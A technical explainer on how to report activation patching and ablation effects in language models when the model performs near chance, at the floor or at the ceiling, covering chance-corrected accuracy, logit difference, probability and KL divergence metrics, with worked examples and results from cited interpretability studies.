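# Reporting patching and ablation effects when the model is weak at the task

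## What patching and ablation measure, and where the model's accuracy enters

In activation patching and ablation, a researcher overwrites some of the numbers that a language model computes on the way to its answer, lets the model finish, and measures how much the answer changes. If overwriting one part changes the answer a lot and overwriting the others barely changes it, that is evidence that the answer depends mainly on that part. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal representations and computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the field's aim as evaluating, predicting and controlling what models do.

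The best-known of these experiments used tasks, or selected examples, that the model nearly always got right. Researchers also apply the same scores to models that often get the task wrong, where the scores can mean something else.

### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier positions in the text to the vector at each position, and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", a small network of artificial neurons) adds the result of a computation on that vector alone. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers call the numbers the model computes along the way activations. A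 component is whatever part of the model they intervene on, e.g. a head, an MLP layer or a direction in the vector space.

After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "Paris" is 2 higher than the logit of "Rome", then "Paris" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as "Rome", whatever the other logits are. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer.

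### One patching experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to find the part of a model that recalls where the Eiffel Tower is. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the experiment as three runs.

1. In the clean run the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations of the components under study. The correct answer is "Paris".
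2. In the corrupted run the model reads "The Colosseum is in". The landmark has changed and the rest of the prompt has not, so a competent model now answers "Rome".
3. In the patched run the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value from the clean run. Everything later in the model computes as usual from there.

In an invented example, the logit difference, Paris minus Rome, is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. Patching one MLP layer in the corrupted run raises it to −1. The patch moves the output by 3 of the 8 logits that separate the two runs, although the model still answers "Rome". The researcher repeats this for every component to map where patching matters. A single patch can change the answer. In a demonstration in *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), copying the layer-20 state at the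 word "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt changed the prediction from Rome to Paris.

Patching can only pick up what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a prompt about the Colosseum. Patching between that prompt and its Italian translation locates where the model represents the language, while patching between it and "The Louvre is in" locates where the model handles the landmark.

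*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, defines the clean prompt as one on which the model shows some desired behaviour. None of the three steps checks this assumption. If the model answers "London" to both prompts, the researcher can still complete all three steps and get a number for every component.

### Where the technique comes from

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took the idea from the statistics of cause and effect. In their analogy, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. Part of the drug's effect therefore runs through the aspirin. Similarly, part of a prompt's effect on a model's answer can run through a neuron. Given "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. With "man" in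 place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%. To measure how much of this change ran through one neuron, they kept the nurse prompt and set that neuron to the value it takes under the man prompt, which is now called a patched run.

They also tested GPT-2 small with random weights. On prompts about professions, the average proportional change in the he/she ratio was 112.28 for the trained model and 0.12 for the random one. If a model lacks the behaviour, there is almost no effect to attribute to its components.

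Two years later, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the method, which they called causal tracing, to look for stored facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its subject (e.g. "The Space Needle"), then restored clean activations piece by piece. They used 1,000 prompts, all of which the model completed correctly. The correct word's average probability was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Restoring a block of up to ten neighbouring MLP layers at the subject's last token raised the average to at most 15.0%, recovering about a third of the drop.

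Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, went from single components to a circuit, a subset of components and connections that together carry out a task. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". They traced GPT-2 small's answer to 26 attention heads. The model was very good at this task. Over 100,000 examples, it favoured the right name over the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

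### Ablation

Ablation measures what the model does without a component. The researcher starts from a clean run and overwrites the component's activation with a value that should not carry the information under study. The three usual replacements differ in what information they preserve.

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros. It is the simplest choice and the crudest, since zero has no special meaning inside the model. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a component's average output as a constant. Huang (2026) points out in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that zeroing can also produce an activation that never occurred in training. Part of the measured effect may then come from giving later layers unusual input.

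Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies across the set but keeps what is constant, so the result depends on which prompts are in the set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. In their original sentences one name always occurs twice, so an average over those would have kept the information that a name is repeated, which helps with the task.

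Resample ablation replaces an activation with the one from a run on another prompt. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with popularizing it. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by swapping activations between inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. When the other prompt is the corrupted prompt of a patching experiment, resample ablation and patching are the same operation.

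The measured effect also depends on where the activation is overwritten. In GPT-2, one matrix mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer. Huang audited a program that zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, which removes a little of every head's output rather than all of one head's. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects from this version had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from the correct version, and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

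### Restoring a corrupted run and breaking a clean one

Patching can go in either direction. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Ablation, like noising, disrupts a clean run.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not mirror images, because some components work only together and others can stand in for each other, as when GPT-2 small's backup heads take over after a researcher ablates the usual ones. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that every single-component patch can flip an answer that no single-component ablation flips.

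When a weak model answers the clean prompt incorrectly, there is no correct answer for an intervention to break, and restoring the clean behaviour restores a mistake.

### Reference points and task competence

An effect means little by itself. Meng and colleagues' 15.0% is a low probability for a correct answer, and it is informative only when compared with the 8.47% of the corrupted run and the 27.0% of the clean run. The difference between those two runs on the chosen metric is the clean-corrupted gap, here about 18.5 percentage points.

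For circuits, the fully ablated model takes the place of the corrupted run. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) measures three conditions: the unmodified model, the model with all heads and MLP neurons mean-ablated, and the model with only the MLP neurons outside the circuit mean-ablated. Faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, is then the circuit's place on the scale between the other two:

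$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{ablated}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{ablated}}}$$

where $m$ is the metric. The scale is not fixed by nature. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small and reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often lead to significantly different scores.

Chance accuracy is another reference point. The runs do not measure it, and it depends on how answers are scored. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a distribution of prompts, a rule that fixes the correct answer, and a measure of success. On the sentences of Wang and colleagues, a random choice between the two names is right half the time, whereas a random token from the whole vocabulary is almost never right. GPT-2 XL's accuracy of 49.0% on Zhang and Nanda's pairs of facts therefore shows a real but inconsistent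 ability, because the questions are open-ended. The same accuracy on a two-option test would show no ability, because chance would be 50%.

The chance level should be the score of the best strategy that ignores the question, which need not be random guessing. Huang asked GPT-2 small to add two numbers, each between 1 and 20, and it got 0.0% right. Always answering 21, the most common sum, would get 5% right.

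Task competence is how far the clean run's performance lies above the chance level:

$$\text{task competence} = \text{clean accuracy} - \text{chance level}$$

GPT-2 small's competence on the two-name task is 99.3 − 50 = 49.3 points out of a possible 50. Competence differs from the clean-corrupted gap. If we count "Paris" as correct on every "Paris or Rome?" prompt, a perfect model scores 100% on the Eiffel Tower prompts and 0% on the Colosseum prompts. The gap is 100 points while competence is 50, because the corrupted prompts push the model towards "Rome", whereas a guesser is not pushed towards either answer.

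### A model that is right on 35% of four-option questions

Suppose a model answers 35% of four-option questions correctly, and the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters. Chance is 25%, so the model's task competence is 10 points. An ablation that removes all of this competence and leaves the model guessing lowers its accuracy by 10 points. In a model with 95% accuracy, the same ablation would lower accuracy by 70 points. Ablating a component that carries half of the weaker model's competence would lower its accuracy by only about 5 points.

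Part of what looks like success is also guessing. Suppose that the model retrieves the answer on a fraction $k$ of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.35, \qquad k \approx 0.13.$$

Of every 35 correct answers, about 13 come from retrieval and 22 from luck. Real models don't always either retrieve the answer or guess at random. They may rule out one option and guess among the other three, or favor the letter A. But the estimate gives the right scale, and an uneven answer key lowers it further. If A is correct on 30% of the questions, always answering A scores 30%, which leaves only 5 points of competence.

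The clean run is wrong on the remaining 65% of questions. Zhang and colleagues argue that an account of a model's mechanism should cover its errors as well as its successes. Still, a patch that reproduces these wrong answers is poor evidence about how the model finds the right answer.

Researchers report the results of patching and ablation in five main ways. A change in raw accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right in the clean run minus the share it gets right after the intervention. A change in logit difference, or in the probability of the correct answer, measures how much the intervention shifts the output towards or away from that answer. Fraction recovered is the change a patch causes divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patched runs in which the model gives the answer that a hypothesised algorithm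 predicts for the same swap. A random-component baseline compares the effect of the chosen components with the effects of randomly chosen components of the same number and kind.

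## Changes in raw accuracy near chance, floor and ceiling

The simplest way to report an ablation is as a drop in accuracy, in percentage points, but the size of the drop also depends on how accurate the model was beforehand. The same internal effect can lower accuracy by 19 points on one set of questions and by 2 points on another.

### Accuracy as a count of margins above zero

For each question, let the margin be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of its strongest rival. The model is right when the margin is positive, so accuracy is the share of questions with a margin above zero:

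$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[m_i > 0]$$

where $m_i$ is the margin on question $i$ and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, set out the steps for multiple-choice tests. The evaluator takes the model's probability for each option, ignores the rest of the vocabulary, rescales the options to sum to 1 and picks the largest. The question scores 1 if that option is correct and 0 if it isn't. An answer that wins by 0.01 logits counts the same as one that wins by 10.

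Suppose the margins follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 2, and an ablation lowers every margin by 1. Accuracy is then $\Phi(\mu/2)$ before the ablation and $\Phi((\mu-1)/2)$ after it, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Mean margin in the clean run | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after ablation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.3% | 84.1% | 9.2 points |
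| 0 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1 points |
| −4 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.7 points |

The ablation changes the logits in the same way in all three rows. The drop in accuracy equals the share of questions whose clean margin was between 0 and 1, because only those go from right to wrong. That share peaks at 19.7%, when the mean margin is 0.5, and shrinks towards both ends. Someone who compared raw drops would conclude that the component matters eleven times as much in the middle row as in the bottom one.

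The change in accuracy also depends on the spread of the margins. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2, the same ablation lowers accuracy from 50.0% to 2.3% when the mean margin is 0, but by less than 0.01 percentage points when the mean margin is 3.

Real ablations don't lower every margin equally, and the middle row has to be read differently on a two-option test. A model that scores 50% on such a test by guessing has no knowledge to lose, so an ablation that takes it to 30.9% has pushed it towards wrong answers. On open-ended questions, where guessing almost never works, the same fall can be a loss of ability.

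Even when an ablation removes knowledge, the drop in accuracy depends on which other components are still intact. Suppose a two-option test has a mean margin of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and two components each supply half of the mean margin. Ablating either one alone lowers accuracy from 93.3% to 77.3%, a drop of 16 points. Ablating the other as well lowers accuracy to 50%, a further drop of 27 points.

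### Small and sudden drops in real models

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) gives a clear example near the ceiling. It studies the two-name task ("John gave a drink to") in Pythia, a family of open models released with snapshots from throughout training. In each fully trained model, Dahiya and Blondin found the attention head that most weakened the preference for the right name when they replaced its output with its average. Replacing it lowered the logit difference by 2.66 in the 160-million-parameter model, 1.76 in the 410-million-parameter model and 1.59 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Accuracy after the replacement was still 78%, 90% and 99%, respectively. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could easily dismiss the most important head in the largest model.

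If the damage continues, accuracy can collapse suddenly. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed layers one by one from three models and tracked the average margin on multiple-choice questions. Removing late layers shrank the margin but left it positive, and the models kept choosing the correct option. When the removals reached earlier layers, the margin turned negative and accuracy collapsed.

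Scoring does not cause every sudden drop, though. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) also reports that question-answering accuracy falls sharply to chance as layers are removed. The error in next-token prediction, a continuous measure, jumped at about the same point. After some retraining, that error instead rose slowly and steadily through the region where accuracy collapsed. Similarly, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that accuracy and two continuous scores all began to improve at the same stage of training. Checking a continuous score first can help avoid wrongly attributing a sudden change to the threshold.

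When clean accuracy is at the floor, as it was for GPT-2 small on Huang's addition task (0.0%), no ablation can lower it. An unchanged score is informative only if it could have fallen. When Shi and colleagues removed layer 16, 17, 18 or 19 on its own from Llama3-8B, accuracy stayed between 79.9% and 80.9% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and between 56.8% and 58.1% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Both tests have two options, so chance is 50%. On PIQA the model could have lost about 30 points before reaching chance, so the stable accuracy is fairly good evidence that none of these layers is essential to the task on its own. On WinoGrande it could have lost only 7 or 8 points, so the stable accuracy is much weaker evidence.

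### Correcting for chance

The usual correction rescales accuracy $a$ by the chance level $c$:

$$s = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

A model that guesses at random scores 0 on average, and a perfect model scores 1. The model that gets 35% on four-option questions scores about 0.13, which matches the earlier estimate of how often it retrieves the answer. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies the formula to each question separately because its questions have different numbers of options.

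Scores below chance are negative, down to −1 when chance is 1/2 and −1/3 when it is 1/4. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machines, keeps these negative values instead of rounding them up to zero, so the average reflects when a model does worse than guessing. This is a good rule for ablation studies too, since some ablated models fall below chance.

The correction makes different answer formats comparable, but it does not undo the effect of the threshold. With $c$ fixed, it divides every drop by $1 - c$, so the three unequal drops in the table would all grow by the same factor and stay unequal.

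The chance level $c$ depends on the scoring rule. Dahiya and Blondin found that one early snapshot of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model ranked the right name above the repeated name on only 31.7% of prompts. Chance is 50% in a forced choice between two names, so the corrected score is about −0.37, far below chance. But on 98.67% of prompts the model's most probable next token was neither name. If the model can answer with any token, accuracy is at most 1.33% and chance is close to zero, so the corrected score is at the floor, between 0 and about 0.01.

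When a model scores below chance, damaging its input or its internal computation can look like an improvement. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the second mention of the repeated name with a third name, forced-choice accuracy rose from 30.9% to 50.4%. The edit removed the repetition that had biased the model towards the wrong name, so the model went back to choosing between the two names at random. In another of their tests, replacing the outputs of early MLP layers with outputs from other prompts raised accuracy from 29.7% to 60.3%.

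*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical rules with mixed answer formats, sets chance at 1/2 for a yes/no answer, $1/N$ for a choice from a list of $N$, and 0 for free text and numbers. Zero is too low if some answers are common, as some sums are in Huang's addition task.

Accuracy is also harder to interpret when a model favours one option. Shi and colleagues found that their heavily pruned models stayed biased towards particular options, so a destructive ablation may take accuracy to the favoured option's share of the answer key instead of 25%. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice questions, corrects for this by placing the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn and averaging the four accuracies. If a model ignores the content of the options, the rates at which it picks the four positions add up to 100%, so the average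 is exactly 25% however strong its preference. One model in the study, Nova Pro, had a clear preference but averaged 27.1%, which was not distinguishable from chance. Reordering doesn't help if the wording of an option gives the answer away.

The score expected from chance also rises when researchers try several set-ups and keep the best. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, use the expected best score among several random guessers as the baseline. For example, the best of ten independent guessers on 100 two-option questions gets about 58% on average. In their tests of six models on 16 tasks, more than 20% of the results that beat ordinary chance failed to beat this stricter baseline. The stricter baseline also applies when a researcher picks the prompt template with the highest clean accuracy out of ten and treats that accuracy as proof that the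 model can do the task.

### Searching for components and confirming that a behaviour is gone

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which tests components one at a time to find which are involved, from confirmatory patching, which typically changes many at once to test a hypothesised circuit. They recommend against using accuracy for exploratory patching because usually many components contribute to an answer and none is decisive. A discrete metric like accuracy can then hide an important contributor that doesn't cross the threshold on its own, or make one contributor look like the only one that matters because it does cross the threshold.

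Suppose the correct answer trails by 0.5 logits in a corrupted run, and patching three heads separately raises its margin by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Only the third patch changes the answer, so only the third head affects accuracy, although each of the other two has two-thirds of its effect on the margin. In a demonstration on GPT-2 medium, Heimersheim and Nanda show that the rank of the correct answer jumps at around layer 15 and does not reflect any of the other changes that patching causes.

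Continuous scores have problems too. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely scores on single questions follow the amount of computation used in training. On one science test, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities to the listed options, only 40% of questions exceeded 0.75, and scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Much of the weakening therefore came from the rescaling, which made the score depend on the wrong options as well. Their data are about training, not ablation, but an ablation can also change a score by changing the probabilities of the wrong options.

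Heimersheim and Nanda think discrete metrics can be a good fit for confirmation, because whether the model gets the question right is in some sense what the researcher cares about. If a circuit is supposed to be necessary for a task, and ablating it takes accuracy from 95% to chance, the behaviour is gone in the plainest sense. This test requires clean accuracy well above chance, and the ablated accuracy should be compared with chance, which is zero only for some scoring rules.

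A model may still have the information after its accuracy drops. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and asked it questions in nine languages. On average, the model lost 21% of the accuracy it could lose when it had to write the answer, and 5% when it chose among four options. Where it could no longer write an answer but still picked the right option, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 in the whole vocabulary. A token must outrank about 152,000 others to be written, but the correct option in a multiple-choice question only has to outrank three.

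Wen and colleagues also sampled ten answers per question. After pruning, accuracy on the model's top answer fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the ten fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. The pruned model answers fewer questions correctly, but the drop in top-answer accuracy is not enough to show that it has lost the knowledge.

### Ablating heads only on problems of middling difficulty

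Another way to avoid the floor and the ceiling is to choose problems on which the model's accuracy is near neither. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model that writes out long solutions before it answers. They had identified "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences of the solution, and wanted to know whether the model's accuracy depends more on these heads than on others.

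The study used 32 problems from the MATH competition set that the untouched model solved between 10% and 90% of the time, and ran each problem 16 times. Because the model samples its words at random, it might solve a problem in, say, 11 of the 16 runs, so accuracy on a single problem can take values between 0% and 100%. Clean accuracy averaged 64.1%, which left plenty of room for it to rise or fall.

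For comparison they ablated control heads, the same number in each layer, chosen at random from the heads they had not selected. Receiver heads are more common in late layers, so without this matching a difference might only have shown that late layers matter more. Ablating 128 of the model's 1,920 heads made no significant difference to accuracy, whichever kind they chose. The larger ablations did:

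| Heads ablated | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

With 512 heads, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). In some late layers, more than half the heads were receiver heads, leaving too few others to serve as controls. In those layers, Bogdan and colleagues used the heads that concentrated their attention least, so some heads were in both groups. They also counted solutions that had not reached an answer within 16,384 tokens as wrong. Excluding those solutions gave accuracies of 29% and 39%, nearly the same difference.

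Without the controls, the result would have looked far stronger. Ablating 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy by 36.4 points, but ablating 512 control heads lowered it by 26.8, so roughly three-quarters of the drop also occurs with other heads. Only the remaining 9.6 points are evidence that receiver heads are special, and this gap appears only when more than a quarter of the model's heads are ablated.

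The experiment used only problems the model solves 10–90% of the time. A given internal effect changes accuracy most on these problems, so the drop on all of MATH could be much smaller. The experiment also doesn't show whether receiver heads matter on problems the model always solves, which it may solve in a different way. With only 32 problems, the estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for clean accuracy runs from 56.0% to 72.1%. Which problems fall in the 10–90% range also depends on the model. A stronger model would need a harder set, so a difference between the two models' drops could come from the problems.

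## Logit differences and probabilities when the model prefers the wrong answer

When accuracy is at the floor, researchers usually switch to a continuous metric, because almost any intervention changes a model's logits, even on questions it never gets right. GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on Huang's addition task, but the log-probability of the correct sum averaged −7.44, equivalent to a probability of about 0.06%, and could still rise or fall. Such changes are hard to interpret because, if a model prefers the wrong answer, an intervention that merely damages it can raise the score.

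### Logits, log-probabilities and probabilities

Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives the log-probability of the correct answer $c$:

$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels when we subtract the log-probability of a wrong answer $w$:

$$\log p_c - \log p_w = z_c - z_w$$

The logit difference equals the difference in log-probabilities. If an ablation lowers it from −2 to −3, the wrong answer goes from about 7 times to about 20 times as probable as the correct one. The model is wrong both times, so accuracy doesn't change.

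Logit effects roughly add because the outputs of the heads and MLP layers add up in one vector, which the model multiplies by a matrix to get the logits. A head that always writes 1 extra logit in favour of "Mary" over "John" contributes 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other components contribute. Its effect on the probability of "Mary" does depend on them. Heimersheim and Nanda note that 2 extra logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against all other tokens by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, with these results:

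| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.3 points | 1.99 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 38.1 points | 0.57 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 0.01 |

The logit difference rises by 2 in every row. Weak models are often in the top row, where the probability barely moves but the log-probability rises by nearly 2. In the bottom row, log-probability is a poor measure of the effect because the model is already almost certain of the correct answer, so it can barely rise.

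The addition is only approximate because LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size before the model computes the logits. A component that lengthens the vector therefore shrinks what every other component contributes. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 small with an estimate that held the rescaling fixed. On average, the estimates were off by 49% of the true effect's size. The error was zero in a version of the model that they had retrained to work without LayerNorm. Components also interact through later layers, as when backup heads take over from ablated ones.

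KL divergence compares the model's whole output with that of the clean run:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i p_i^{\text{clean}} \log \frac{p_i^{\text{clean}}}{p_i}$$

KL divergence is zero when an intervention leaves every probability unchanged from the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda think it is a good metric for comparing full outputs, although it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. A more basic problem with a weak model is that the formula doesn't take into account which answer is correct. Suppose the clean run gives the correct answer 10% and a wrong answer 90%. An intervention that gives each answer 50% has a KL divergence of 0.37. One that corrects the mistake, giving the correct answer 90% and the wrong answer 10%, has a KL divergence of 1.76 and so counts as the larger change.

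### Zhang and Nanda's comparison of metrics

In 2023, research groups used different patching metrics, and Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice affected the findings. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts like the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum pair, on which GPT-2 XL was right 49.0% of the time. Meng and colleagues had claimed that the model recalls a fact while it processes the last token of the subject. To check this, Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at every token of the prompt. They divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

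| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With replaced subjects, the last token appears to matter four times as much as the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only slightly more when measured by logit difference. With noise, the middle tokens appear to matter more than the last when measured by logit difference. A likely reason, given by Heimersheim and Nanda, is that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and suppresses them elsewhere, which makes patching plots look too sharp.

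The ratios appear to average over all 145 pairs, including the roughly half of prompts that GPT-2 XL got wrong. We can't tell from the ratios alone whether the last token matters more when the model recalls the fact than when it fails to.

Zhang and Nanda also found that measuring effects by probability can miss a harmful component. In the two-name task, a few of GPT-2 small's heads favor the wrong name. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping a name, the originally correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower cut-off at −0.027. One of the harmful heads scored −0.022, so they missed it. They detected it with logit difference and KL divergence, and also with probability when they corrupted the prompt with noise instead,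 which left the correct name at 0.13, so a patch could lower it by more.

When a model is weak at a task, ablation can't lower the correct answer's probability by much because that probability is already close to zero in the clean run. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.03, ablating even its most helpful component can't lower that probability by more than 0.03.

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, partly because it cancels out components that raise both answers equally, such as a head that favours names in general. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) also settled on an average logit difference after comparing several metrics, because the probabilities fell within a narrow range. But when a model is weak at the task, this cancellation can hide how unlikely both answers are. The logit difference is 0.69 whether the two answers have probabilities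 of 60% and 30% or of 2% and 1%, though in the second case the model will almost certainly say something else. *Beyond Patching* (2026) therefore adds the difference in probability for tasks where other tokens may take up much of the probability. That difference is 0.30 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

### Damage that looks like help

Suppose a model prefers the wrong answer by 2 logits and an ablation halves all its logits. The logit difference rises from −2 to −1. On a two-option question, the probability of the correct answer rises from 12% to 27%, although the ablation adds no information about the question. On a question the model got right by 2 logits, the same ablation lowers the difference to 1.

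In general, multiplying all logits by a factor $a$ between 0 and 1 changes the logit difference $d$ by

$$\Delta d = (a - 1)\,d$$

which is positive whenever $d$ is negative. If a model is wrong by 2 logits on 60% of questions and right by 2 logits on the other 40%, halving its logits moves the average from −0.4 to −0.2. Accuracy stays at 40%. A researcher who reports only the average would see an improvement in a model that has become less sure of everything.

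Heimersheim and Nanda warn that damaging even a competent model can raise the logit difference. The corrupted run usually favours the corrupted prompt's answer, so its logit difference is negative. Any patch that indiscriminately damages the model and flattens its output will then raise the difference. When the model is weak, the clean run's logit difference can also be negative, so ablations can produce the same false improvement.

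Some neurons roughly scale all the logits. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in GPT-2, LLaMA 2 and several other models. These neurons write almost entirely in directions that hardly affect the logits, but their output lengthens the final residual stream vector, so LayerNorm shrinks all the logits together. Ablating them changes the model's confidence but rarely its top answer. Baroni and colleagues found that these neurons were inactive in their models without LayerNorm, which supports this explanation.

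Stolfo and colleagues also found that confidence-lowering neurons make predictions worse when the model is right and better when it is wrong. On a task the model fails, ablating such a neuron would tend to make a negative logit difference more negative. The neuron would then look like part of the mechanism for finding the correct answer, even though it only lowers the model's confidence.

Heimersheim and Nanda's remedy is to check the logit or log-probability of each answer separately. In this invented example, three interventions have the same effect on the logit difference:

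| | Log-probability of correct answer | Log-probability of wrong answer | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Correct answer gains | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer loses | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Both lose | −5 | −4 | −1 |

Only the "correct answer gains" row looks like recall of the answer. In the bottom row, the intervention has made both answers less likely. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports patching results in this form, giving the logit difference alongside the log-probability of each answer for all 36 layers of a Qwen3 model on 160 prompt pairs.

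This check has limits. Heimersheim and Nanda list log-probability and probability as free of the false improvement. That is right for severe damage, because a completely flat output would give each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens a probability of only 0.002%. Mild flattening is different. If we multiply the logits by $a$, then at $a = 1$

$$\frac{d \log p_c}{da} = z_c - \sum_j p_j z_j$$

Shrinking the logits slightly raises the log-probability of the correct answer whenever its logit is below the probability-weighted average of all the logits. It normally is when a model is confident in a wrong answer.

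If the score considers only two options, checking each option's probability separately can't distinguish halving the logits from adding 1 logit to the correct answer. Both take the difference from −2 to −1 and produce identical probabilities. To tell them apart, a researcher needs questions the model gets right, where halving lowers a difference of 2 to 1 and adding 1 logit to the correct answer raises it to 3.

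### The choice of wrong answer

Suppose a model given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" assigns London a logit of 8, Paris 5 and Rome 3, so it outputs "London". The logit difference is +2 for Paris minus Rome and −3 for Paris minus London. Patching between the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts, with Paris minus Rome as the metric, might correctly locate components that favour Paris over Rome. But these components don't produce the answer "Paris", because the model never outputs it.

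*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) points out that choosing from a fixed set of options requires a less precise probability distribution than producing the answer. The early Pythia snapshot whose top token was almost never either of the two names is an extreme case of the gap between choosing and producing. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) found that changing the prompt format could substantially raise the total probability of the options while the accuracy of some models, such as OpenAI's davinci, stayed about the same.

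Some researchers compare an answer with the average of its rivals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the mean logit of nine alternative confidence levels from the logit of the level the model originally chose. An average can hide a strong rival. If the London example had a third wrong answer with a logit of −2, the three rivals would average 3, and Paris would be 2 logits above that average but still below London. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly point out that knowing how much probability falls on wrong options on average reveals little about whether any one of them is more probable than the correct answer on a given question.

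Reporting the model's top answer also helps. The study of verbal confidence counts how often an intervention changes the model's top token. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures how the correct option's logit changes relative to the mean logit of all four options, and separately checks whether the correct option's logit becomes the highest.

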